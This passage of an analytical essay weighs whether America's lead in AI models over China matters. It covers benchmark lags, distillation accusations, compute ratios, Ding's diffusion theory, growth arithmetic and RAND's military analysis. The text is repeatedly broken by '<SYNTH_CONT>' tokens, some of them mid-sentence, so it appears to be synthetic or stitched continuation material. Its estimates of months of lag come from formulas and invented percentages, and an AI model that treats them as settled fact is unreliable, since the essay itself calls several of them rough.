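All of these sources put the US ahead, and the middle of the range is about six months. The longest recent lag, CAISI's eight months, is only at the low end of what the formula predicts.

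### Why the measures disagree

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Both can be right, because the gap in CAISI's own results varies widely by test. On one mathematics contest, the model scored 97 percent against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent against 78. CAISI is part of a government that wants to win this competition, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is hard to accuse it of picking tests that suited it.

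Measured lags are generally longer on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data. Some of the difference could also come from subject matter, since private benchmarks often cover harder practical work.

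Even without tuning, a model can be ahead at one kind of work and far behind at another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which they gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that powers Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

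The unit used to measure the gap can also mislead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. This is a difference in scores, and when both models are close to full marks, a small difference can represent a lot of time. DeepSeek V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contest, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind overall.

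The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. When Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, the lag was about 52 days. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that only one model scored higher on another Artificial Analysis index. Headlines could therefore report the same model's lag as "under two months" or "three months".

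Several of these figures compare open models with closed ones. Analysts often use them to estimate how far China trails America because Chinese companies make the best open models, but the comparison is imperfect. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon has plenty of chips, so an open model can lag for reasons other than its country's supply of compute. The comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models. Anthropic says Chinese labs increasingly keep their best work proprietary, and if so, open-weight figures could make China look further behind than it is.

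Unreleased models probably have the opposite effect. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, but did not put a model of that class on general sale until June. An index of public models would have missed about two months of that lead. Chinese companies also test models before release, so the effect on the measured gap depends on the difference between the US and Chinese delays, which outsiders cannot measure.

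### Distillation and the dispute over it

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many prompts, keeping the good answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets much of the benefit of the rival's research without paying for it. Most AI companies distil their own large models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms.

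American accusations of distillation have grown stronger. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

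Distillation on this scale almost certainly took place, but how much it contributed is harder to establish. Epoch AI examined a case in which DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Distillation passed on R1's ability in mathematics far better than its ability in science. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3 percent, but only 49.1 percent on a harder test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5 percent.

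Epoch AI guesses that, averaged over broader sets of tests, distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. Distillation doesn't have to take much data. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a whole word), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But Epoch AI also points out that to reason well, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes compute.

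Under the formula, with g at 13, the guessed threefold saving in compute would shorten the lag by about five months, whatever the ratio between the two countries. That would be more than half of the roughly nine-month lag expected from America's sevenfold advantage in chips.

Moonshot denies that it works this way. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site, quotes the company as attributing K3's gains to original changes in the model's design. The commentary also argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot put it in the lead, and that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences. The timing of that improvement is fair evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on distillation. The evidence would be stronger if anyone knew how much Moonshot had collected before then, or how much still gets through.

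Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, finds the accusation of copying hard to reconcile with the fact that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter essay, suggests a simpler explanation, that Z.ai "is very good at what they do", having worked on the same line of models since 2021. But a skilled team can also copy, and it gets more out of the answers from another company's model than a poor team would.

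The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results support the distillation charge. American companies block many cyber requests, and a copy should be weakest where the original refuses to answer. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2, made by another of the accused companies, was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability.

The American crackdown on distillation offers a better test, because if Chinese models depend heavily on distillation, their lag should grow over the next few releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months under the combined pressure of chip controls and action against distillation. Even that increase would not show how much each contributed. Raschka measured a lag of three months six days later, which showed no such increase yet.

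### Other ways of catching up

Published methods probably matter as much as distillation. In the table of predicted lags, a follower with current methods is 6 to 13 months closer to the leader than one with the same chips but outdated methods. Followers can learn quickly even when the leader publishes little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies had their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

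Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. This probably helps China less than America, because more of the movement is towards America. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

China also uses more chips than it officially buys. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs in data centres in Southeast Asia. King estimated that renting compute could raise China's total by more than 60 percent. That increase would shorten the lag by about two months when g is 13.

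Finally, a country does not train its best model on all of its chips. The chips are split among several companies, which use most of them to serve customers or run experiments. If America has 72 units of compute and puts 5 percent into its largest training run, while China has 10 units and puts in 15 percent, the ratio between the two runs is 2.4 instead of 7.2, and the predicted lag falls from nine months to four. Those percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Comparing companies instead of countries makes China's position look worse, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At that ratio the formula predicts a lag of 11 months or more for Z.ai, but its GLM-5.2 was only four to six months behind.

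These effects cannot all be as large as the examples suggest. Subtracting five months for distillation and two for rented chips from a predicted lag of nine months would leave two, which is shorter than nearly every measured lag. Perhaps distillation saves less than a factor of three, or American companies gain almost as much from copying as Chinese ones do. Epoch AI thinks American companies probably do gain that much from published ideas, since Chinese labs explain their methods in detail and American labs read the papers.

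### What equal scores can hide

Even if two countries' models score the same, the one with more compute may still have an advantage. Anthropic argues that compute is also used for experiments, which produce better algorithms, so an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and Epoch AI notes that many of the field's main advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Even Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them that expense. But a discovery compounds for its owner only while it stays secret, and the lead of OpenAI's o1 lasted only months.

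Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run. With equally capable models and seven times as many chips as China, America could set seven times as many AI agents to work on software, research or cyber defence.

A weaker model makes a shortage of chips worse, because it needs more attempts, and so more computing power, to get the same result. The British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded once, while the two best American models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. If attempts are independent, Kimi K3 would need around ten to have the same chance of success as either American model has in one. This estimate is rough, since ten attempts per model is a small sample.

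Low running costs partly make up for this. At list prices, a long run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. But prices are a poor guide to how much computing a model uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive subsidised compute.

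### Whether the lead is lasting

If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the formula predicts that America's lead will stay constant. To lengthen it, America would have to increase the compute ratio R, and each doubling adds only about three months when g is 13.

Graylin thinks the record already refutes the idea that denying chips can preserve a lead. He writes that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. But two or three months is at the low end of current measurements, and comparisons that use a single method show more mixed results. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's figure for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Epoch AI also suspects that the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026. If so, scaling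 would predict a fairly steady lag.

Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow little over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold China back. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI is much less certain about what happens after that, since China may by then make far more of its own chips.

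Months may also become a worse measure of a lead as progress speeds up. If AI systems helping with AI research raised g from 13 to 50, the same tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of seven months instead of eleven, but more would happen in each month. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that it could not tell from its figures how soon open models would make similar jumps. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September, five months later, that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

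## Whether better models make a country richer than its rivals

A lead in AI models makes a country richer than its rivals only if its firms gain more from AI than its rivals' firms do. Many companies in the United States and China now use AI, but most Western executives say it has not yet changed their firm's productivity. The economic half of the second premise is therefore based on forecasts. Scholars of past industrial revolutions also disagree about which kind of lead matters.

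### Leading sectors and diffusion

People who talk about an AI race usually assume leading-sector theory, which holds that each technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. In this theory, the country that dominates innovation in those industries earns near-monopoly profits and pulls ahead of its rivals. A government that believes this will fund frontier research, seek out top scientists and try to keep inventions from leaking abroad.

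The main rival theory is Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory, which he set out in 2024 in an article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. It applies to general-purpose technologies, which need further inventions before they raise productivity. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only once factories had reorganised around it. Ding argues that no country can monopolise such a technology and that the gains take decades to arrive, so the country that gets it into the most workplaces benefits most. He thinks spreading it that widely depends on "skill infrastructure", the schools and technical associations that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

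Under leading-sector theory, growth should come early and from a few industries, whereas Ding expects it to come late and from nearly all industries.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's first case is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. According to FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review from an American think tank, British productivity and industrial output began their steep rise decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared. That is too late to fit leading-sector theory, which predicts early gains. Ding credits the spread of machinery and the factory system through many trades, helped by mechanics' institutes that held night lectures in engineering. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that in the book he asks only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

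In the second case, from 1870 to 1914, Germany had famous chemists and the strongest chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in almost every industry.

The third case is the most informative, because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leader that never came. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many prominent Americans expected it to take over economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding locates the problem in industries that used information technology heavily, where Japan fell far behind America, even though its productivity grew as fast as America's in industries that made the technology.

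Ding also tested statistically, across a larger set of countries, whether those with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. Daniel Drezner, whose review of the book was otherwise critical, considers its quantitative evidence a strength. But the test covers only the first half of the theory, that skills lead to adoption. The second half, that adoption raises a country's place among the great powers, rests on the three historical cases, and only two of those include a change of leader.

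### Objections to the book

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of Ding's book, followed by his reply. Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. This objection matters little for AI, because firms in most industries already use it. Drezner also points out that if the payoff takes decades, the next change in which country leads will be under way long before any politician has a reason to act. Ding replies that his job was to find the answer, even if it is awkward for governments.

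Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the harder problem that Ding identifies the institutions that spread a technology partly by knowing which country succeeded. These institutions were night lectures in one revolution and computer science degrees in another. Ding concedes that he has not specified what makes skill infrastructure effective, so his theory is less useful for predicting which country will succeed than for explaining past successes.

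David Kang criticizes the Japanese case. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could match American total output only with a much higher output per person, which nobody expected. China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of its output per person. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor population absorbs money that the state could otherwise use abroad. By his figures, Japan's GDP peaked at 71 percent of America's, and China's is now about 65 percent.

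That reply supports a definition of power, but it doesn't fully answer Kang. If Japan was too small to overtake America whatever it did, its failure to do so is weak evidence for either theory. The contrast between Japan's computer makers and computer users is more reliable evidence, because it concerns productivity and does not depend on population.

Ding (2023) testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that his evidence concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

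### Applying the theories to AI

America looks well placed under leading-sector theory, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms. But the industry that sells AI is still small compared with a national economy. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) puts the Chinese industry at about $180 billion, under 1 percent of a GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan. Dominating an industry of that size would not by itself shift the balance of power. The industry would have to grow many times over or make its customers much more productive.

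In diffusion theory, the customers matter most, and they don't need a model from their own country. Ding cites an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for over 90 percent of productivity improvements in rich countries. Customers also don't always need the newest model. A firm that has barely begun to use last year's models loses little if it cannot get this year's. A six-month lead could therefore matter less than a difference in how quickly firms learn to use the models they have.

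### How many firms use AI

Victor Seow, another reviewer, asks what counts as successful adoption "and according to whose metrics". Published figures for the share of US firms that have adopted AI range from a quarter to more than half, and the Chinese figures vary even more.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). It rose to about 18 percent after the bureau widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and had reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks down the same survey by firm size. *Which businesses are using AI technology?*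 (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, puts the share of businesses that pay for AI at more than half. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reports a still higher figure.

For China, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports a figure from the national planning agency, and Global Times reports one from the industry ministry. A later *China Focus* article (2026) reports results from a survey by the accountancy firm KPMG.

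| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from the US Census | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Willison, from the US Census | The same, firms with 20–49 staff | 23.8% |
| Willison, from the US Census | The same, firms with 250 or more staff | 40.7% |
| FRED Blog | US businesses that pay for AI | over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four Western countries that use AI | 69% |
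| Global Times, from the industry ministry | Larger Chinese manufacturers that use AI | over 30% |
| Xinhua, from the planning agency | AI "penetration" of China's key industries | over 80% |
| Xinhua, from KPMG | Chinese firms with AI agents in their IT departments | 81% |

The two Chinese agencies published figures of 30 and 80 percent within days of each other. The 80 percent is for "penetration", which could mean that 80 percent of firms use AI or that some firms do in 80 percent of industries, so the ministry's 30 percent is more useful. It falls within the range for American firms with at least 20 staff, although the questions were different. KPMG did ask firms in different countries about the same thing, and its figure was 81 percent for China and 69 percent globally. None of these figures suggests that American firms are far ahead in adopting AI, and Chinese firms may be level with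 them.

All of these figures count any firm that uses AI, however little. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This helps explain why nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years, even though 69 percent of firms use AI.

### AI Plus and the diffusion deficit

China's government now promotes diffusion through its AI Plus initiative, which covers the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The initiative encourages the use of AI across industries, with mining and disaster response among the priorities. More than 30 national pilot bases test applications and turn the successful ones into standards that other firms can copy cheaply. The emphasis has changed since the 2017 plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation.

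Ding doubts that this approach will work. He says central direction can spread high-speed rail, but that small and medium-sized firms adopt a general-purpose technology only when the market gives them reasons to. Officials and industry bodies in China also acknowledge obstacles. Global Times lists high deployment costs and the difficulty of selling one product to many firms when their uses are small and dissimilar.

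Ding's larger argument is that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is far better at inventing technology than at adopting it. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, his 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, compares China with the Soviet Union. By 1970 the Soviet Union devoted a larger share of its output to research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, roughly the same advantage China has in new STEM doctorates today. A comparison of nine areas of technology found the Soviet Union the most successful at pioneering innovations and the least successful at spreading them through the economy. Many scholars and policymakers saw it as a rising technological giant in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 1970s its productivity growth had slowed and it was clear that they had greatly overestimated it.

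In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding assesses China largely by its use of cloud computing, through which most firms get access to AI. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Ding also reports that in 2020 fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun to use data-based predictions in their business. He then counts the universities able to train an average AI engineer, which he defines as those with at least one researcher who has published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21, the United States had 159 and China had 29.

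This evidence shows that China had a deficit around 2020, but it is a much weaker guide to 2026. The cloud comparison may also exaggerate the gap. McKinsey's *Public cloud in China* notes that most Chinese companies then preferred private clouds, so a count of public-cloud customers would miss them. The university count measures where AI researchers work, which is only a rough guide to how many engineers a country trains. If the ministry's 30 percent and KPMG's 81 percent are roughly right, Chinese firms have since caught up in acquiring AI, but they may not have caught up in profiting from it. Ding reports that China's productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after it, despite all its digital technology.

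### When a technology happens to suit a country

In leading-sector theory a country gains by inventing a technology, and in diffusion theory by adopting it, but a country can also gain through luck. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) compares a major technology to a change in climate, which favours some species for traits they already had. Railways benefited countries rich in the raw materials for steel. Before the industrial revolution, a state's military power depended mostly on how many men it could field, and afterwards factories counted for more.

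Daniels and Chang expect AI to make population less important, because machines will do routine mental work. They also expect good scientists and engineers to become more valuable, because AI will multiply what they can do. If they are right about population, Kang's argument from China's population will weaken over time. The prediction about scientists less clearly favors one country, since China trains more of them but the United States has been better at attracting the best. Daniels and Chang also suggest that AI could help authoritarian states, which already collect a lot of data on their citizens and could use it to manage their economies slightly better.

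The approach has the same weakness that Wei and Solingen found in Ding's, but to a greater degree. After a country has won, almost any of its traits looks like an advantage. China's ageing workforce, for example, could be a handicap, or it could give Chinese firms a stronger reason to automate.

### What extra growth adds up to

Suppose two economies start at the same size. One grows at rate g, and the other gains an extra x from AI every year. After t years the faster one is larger by this factor:

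relative size = ((1 + g + x) / (1 + g))^t

With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, the formula gives these results:

| Extra growth per year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5% larger | 10% larger |
| 1 point | 10% larger | 22% larger |
| 3 points | 34% larger | 79% larger |
| 10 points | 2.5 times as large | 6.5 times as large |

Ding's figure of 65 percent means that America's economy is already about 54 percent larger than China's at market exchange rates, yet Washington cannot dictate to Beijing. If two economies started out equal, three extra points of growth a year for a decade would open a smaller gap than that. An advantage of this size is well worth having, and over time it pays for a larger army, but it supports only the claim that AI gives an edge. The claim that AI brings dominance would require growth closer to the bottom row.

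Only the difference between the two countries' gains matters. If both gain ten extra percentage points of annual growth but China's boom starts six months after America's, the delay leaves China about 5 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. If output were doubling every year, the same delay would leave it about 30 percent poorer. So a short lead in models becomes a large lead in wealth only if growth is extraordinarily fast or something prevents the follower from having its own boom.

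### The case for explosive growth, and the case against

No large economy has sustained growth of ten extra points at the frontier of technology. Countries have grown that fast only while catching up with richer ones. The argument that AI could change this starts from labour. An economy can always build more machines, but it cannot build more people, so each new machine has fewer workers to operate it and adds less output. If AI and robots could do every job, the economy could manufacture its own workers, and they would make still more workers. Growth would then follow a simple rule:

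growth = s/p − d

Here s is the share of output that goes into new machines, d is the share of machines that wear out each year, and p is the number of years a machine takes to produce goods worth its own cost. With s at 30 percent and d at 10 percent, machines that pay for themselves in one year give growth of 20 percent a year. If they take two years, growth is 5 percent, and if they take three, it is zero. AI that improved its own design or sped up other research could keep shortening the payback time, which would make growth accelerate.

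Sceptics reply that AI will not do every job, and that the remaining jobs will limit total output. This applies the scarcest-input rule to a whole economy. Suppose people want the results of all kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI does half of the work for free. The workers it frees move to the other half, and total output doubles and then stops rising. A doubling adds about 7 percent a year if it takes ten years, but only 2.3 percent if it takes thirty. If AI did 90 percent of the work, output could rise tenfold, which is 26 percent a year over ten years or 8 percent over thirty.

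The dispute is mainly about how much work AI can take over and how quickly. AI may take over software and office work quickly, but it may be slower to take over building power stations, caring for the sick and getting permits. As automated goods get cheaper, these slower activities take up a growing share of spending. Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, since customers do switch to goods that have become cheaper. But the opposite assumption, that machines will soon do all physical work too, is at least as strong.

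Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years, or slightly less than half a point a year, which is far from explosive growth. They expected output to rise by only 0.8 percent, because about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. They answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and managers have no special skill at foreseeing sudden technological change.

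The lack of any visible effect so far doesn't settle the question either. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom arrived in the 1990s. Ding's theory predicts a long period without visible effects for a technology that will matter a great deal, but we would see the same thing if the technology never mattered much.

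### Agents that do the adopting

Past technologies spread slowly largely because people had to learn them, redesign the workplace and write the software. An AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, can do some of this work by studying a firm's old systems, writing the code that connects them and training the staff. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique in this way and so might spread mainly by copying itself. This reply challenges the core of Ding's theory, because a country that can rent engineering skill from AI has less need for 159 universities to teach it.

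Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a factory in Nanjing where the telecoms company ZTE runs more than 80 agents, which decide what to move to the production line and when. The distance travelled to collect materials fell from over 400 kilometres a month to about 160. It also describes a 29-year-old in Hangzhou with no experience of exporting who used around 80 agents to start a business selling custom baseball caps abroad, and had the whole process working in two months. Xinhua, a state news agency, chose these cases and gives no profit figure for either, but the second is the kind of small firm that Ding expects to adopt late.

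Individual use of AI in China has risen fast. In a survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin and several universities, 47.8 percent of professionals said they used AI every day, up from 31.5 percent a year earlier, though people who use a recruitment site may be keener on technology than most. Firms have been slower to change their rules. About 60 percent had tried "digital employees", but only 13.4 percent had given them formal staff positions with performance targets, and half had vague rules or none about who owns what AI produces. Even agents that are very good at writing code cannot settle questions of ownership and liability for a firm.

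American figures show AI use growing steadily, with no sudden break. On the Census Bureau's narrow question, use rose by about six percentage points in the two years to late 2025. On its broader question, use rose by seven points in the following eleven months. The second rise was faster in percentage points but much slower relative to its starting level, and the change of question makes any comparison rough.

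Faster adoption would not clearly favour the leader. It would make a lead in models worth more, because firms could use a better model before the follower matched it. But it would also help the follower's firms catch up, and Chinese firms already have good open-weight models. America's lasting advantage might then be its ability to run more agents. If agents become a large part of the workforce, running more of them would be something like having a larger population, and that advantage would no longer depend on keeping American models six months ahead.

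## Whether better models win wars

AI has made armed forces much faster at finding and striking targets, but this has not reliably won their wars. The military half of the second premise also depends on forces with the newest AI models beating forces with slightly older ones. No two great powers have yet fought each other with AI, so the evidence comes from models of combat, the history of earlier technologies and campaigns against much weaker opponents.

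### Quality against numbers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, systematically examines how AI might change four competitions in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The researchers assume that AI will remove the shortage of human brainpower that limits armed forces today, and they use simple models and historical cases to work out who would gain. They call their assessment preliminary.

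The American armed forces have long relied on small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. To test that choice, the researchers used equations from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester imagined a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Say the two forces have X and Y units. Each unit in the first force destroys p enemy units per minute, and each unit in the second destroys q. The forces then shrink at these rates:

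dX/dt = −qY and dY/dt = −pX

It follows that pX² − qY² stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts positive, the first force has units left when the second has none. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of its units to each enemy shot.

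A force of 300 cheap drones, each with a quality of 1, has a strength of 300², or 90,000. A force of 100 superior drones has a strength of 100², or 10,000, multiplied by the quality of each drone, so each must be nine times as good to draw.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes how the RAND team applied the law to 1945. Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so three Mustangs per jet were enough to cancel the difference. The team thinks nine to one is about the largest possible advantage in quality over a sophisticated opponent. In another example, 950 simpler drones beat 300 autonomous jets that have the same nine-to-one advantage, though by the square law only about 300 of the drones survive.

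AI matters here because it makes a large force cheaper. A robotic aircraft has no cockpit and no pilot to train, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the same money, a country could buy 4.7 times as many of the robotic aircraft, and each crewed fighter would have to be 22 times as good as one of them for the two forces to be evenly matched.

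The square law assumes that all units can fight at once. If the battle breaks up into duels, strength is quality times number, and the 100 superior drones need to be only three times as good. Cheap aircraft may also lack the range to reach the fight, and an expensive one that can shoot from further away may destroy many of them before they can fire back. The law is still a good reason to take numbers seriously, but it doesn't reliably predict who would win a particular battle.

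If numbers matter this much, AI could favour China, which manufactures more than the United States. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. This suggests that China has a large base for building drones, though it doesn't show how many it could build in a war. If China fielded twice as many drones, each American drone would have to be four times as effective to compensate. Doubling the effectiveness of every American drone would offset only a 41 percent Chinese advantage in numbers.

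America's lead in large models may not help much with drones, because Ukraine's forces already use tiny models on cheap hardware. It could help more if AI speeds up drone design and manufacture. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team also thinks the Pentagon would have to accept losing many of its drones and resist loading each one with costly features. A better model would not bring about those changes in habit.

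### Hiding, finding and command

The RAND team concludes that the fog of war will persist despite AI and may even get worse. AI can combine radar, satellite images and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts can, which could help an army find its enemy. But the team assumes that the side trying to hide will have AI too. Its software could manage swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. Military deception has often depended on a few talented amateurs, and AI could make it routine.

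One of the team's reasons is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because computers solve many NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, well enough in practice. The team's other, better reason is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information that its sensors never collected.

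According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, a program that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and an enemy can spoil those examples by adding signs of fakery to its real signals. A better model is therefore less useful against an opponent who knows it is there. But deception takes effort and equipment, so forcing an enemy to hide all the time is still an advantage.

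The RAND team asked whether AI would let one headquarters direct everything or let small units fight on their own. It assumes that AI would make both more capable, but finds that each would still be limited by the information it has. A unit at the front knows things that headquarters does not, while headquarters knows more about the wider battle. The team therefore expects armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local commanders decide how to achieve them.

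Work inside a headquarters may change more. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that machines take over much of the collecting and interpreting that staff officers now do by hand, so AI does more than speed up existing procedures. Officers who no longer do that work will need other ways to notice the machine's mistakes.

Burdette's study advises American forces to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". None of these obviously requires the world's best model. Both sides have AI in most of the study's comparisons, so it offers more evidence about which military approaches AI will favor than about how much a six-month lead would help.

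### Having a technology and using it well

In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* says that Prussia was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly, and that others then copied it. His adoption capacity theory holds that an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. The need to reorganise can stop even a rich country from adopting an innovation when it knows exactly what it is trying to copy, as when the Soviet Union spent decades trying to master aircraft carriers and failed.

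Reorganisation is hardest when it threatens the people in charge. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. The Pentagon founded Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the project began by sorting drone footage, which threatened nobody's career. The US military declined to fund the X-47B further. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for that decision, though decisions about large weapons programmes usually have several causes.

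Like Ding's theory, this one can become circular if people judge adaptability by who won, a risk that Horowitz admits in arguments about military culture. It is more useful when people use it to make predictions, such as that an air force run by fighter pilots will be slow to replace fighters with swarms.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, studied how armed forces adopted electricity. They found that its effects were broad and slow, much as Ding's diffusion theory says of economies. Their dates for radio and for the electric firing of guns show how long each step took:

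| Use of electricity | First military use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in Germany |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Experts were also bad at predicting which uses would matter. Bradley Fiske, the naval officer who did most to promote electricity in the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", while others expected electric death rays.

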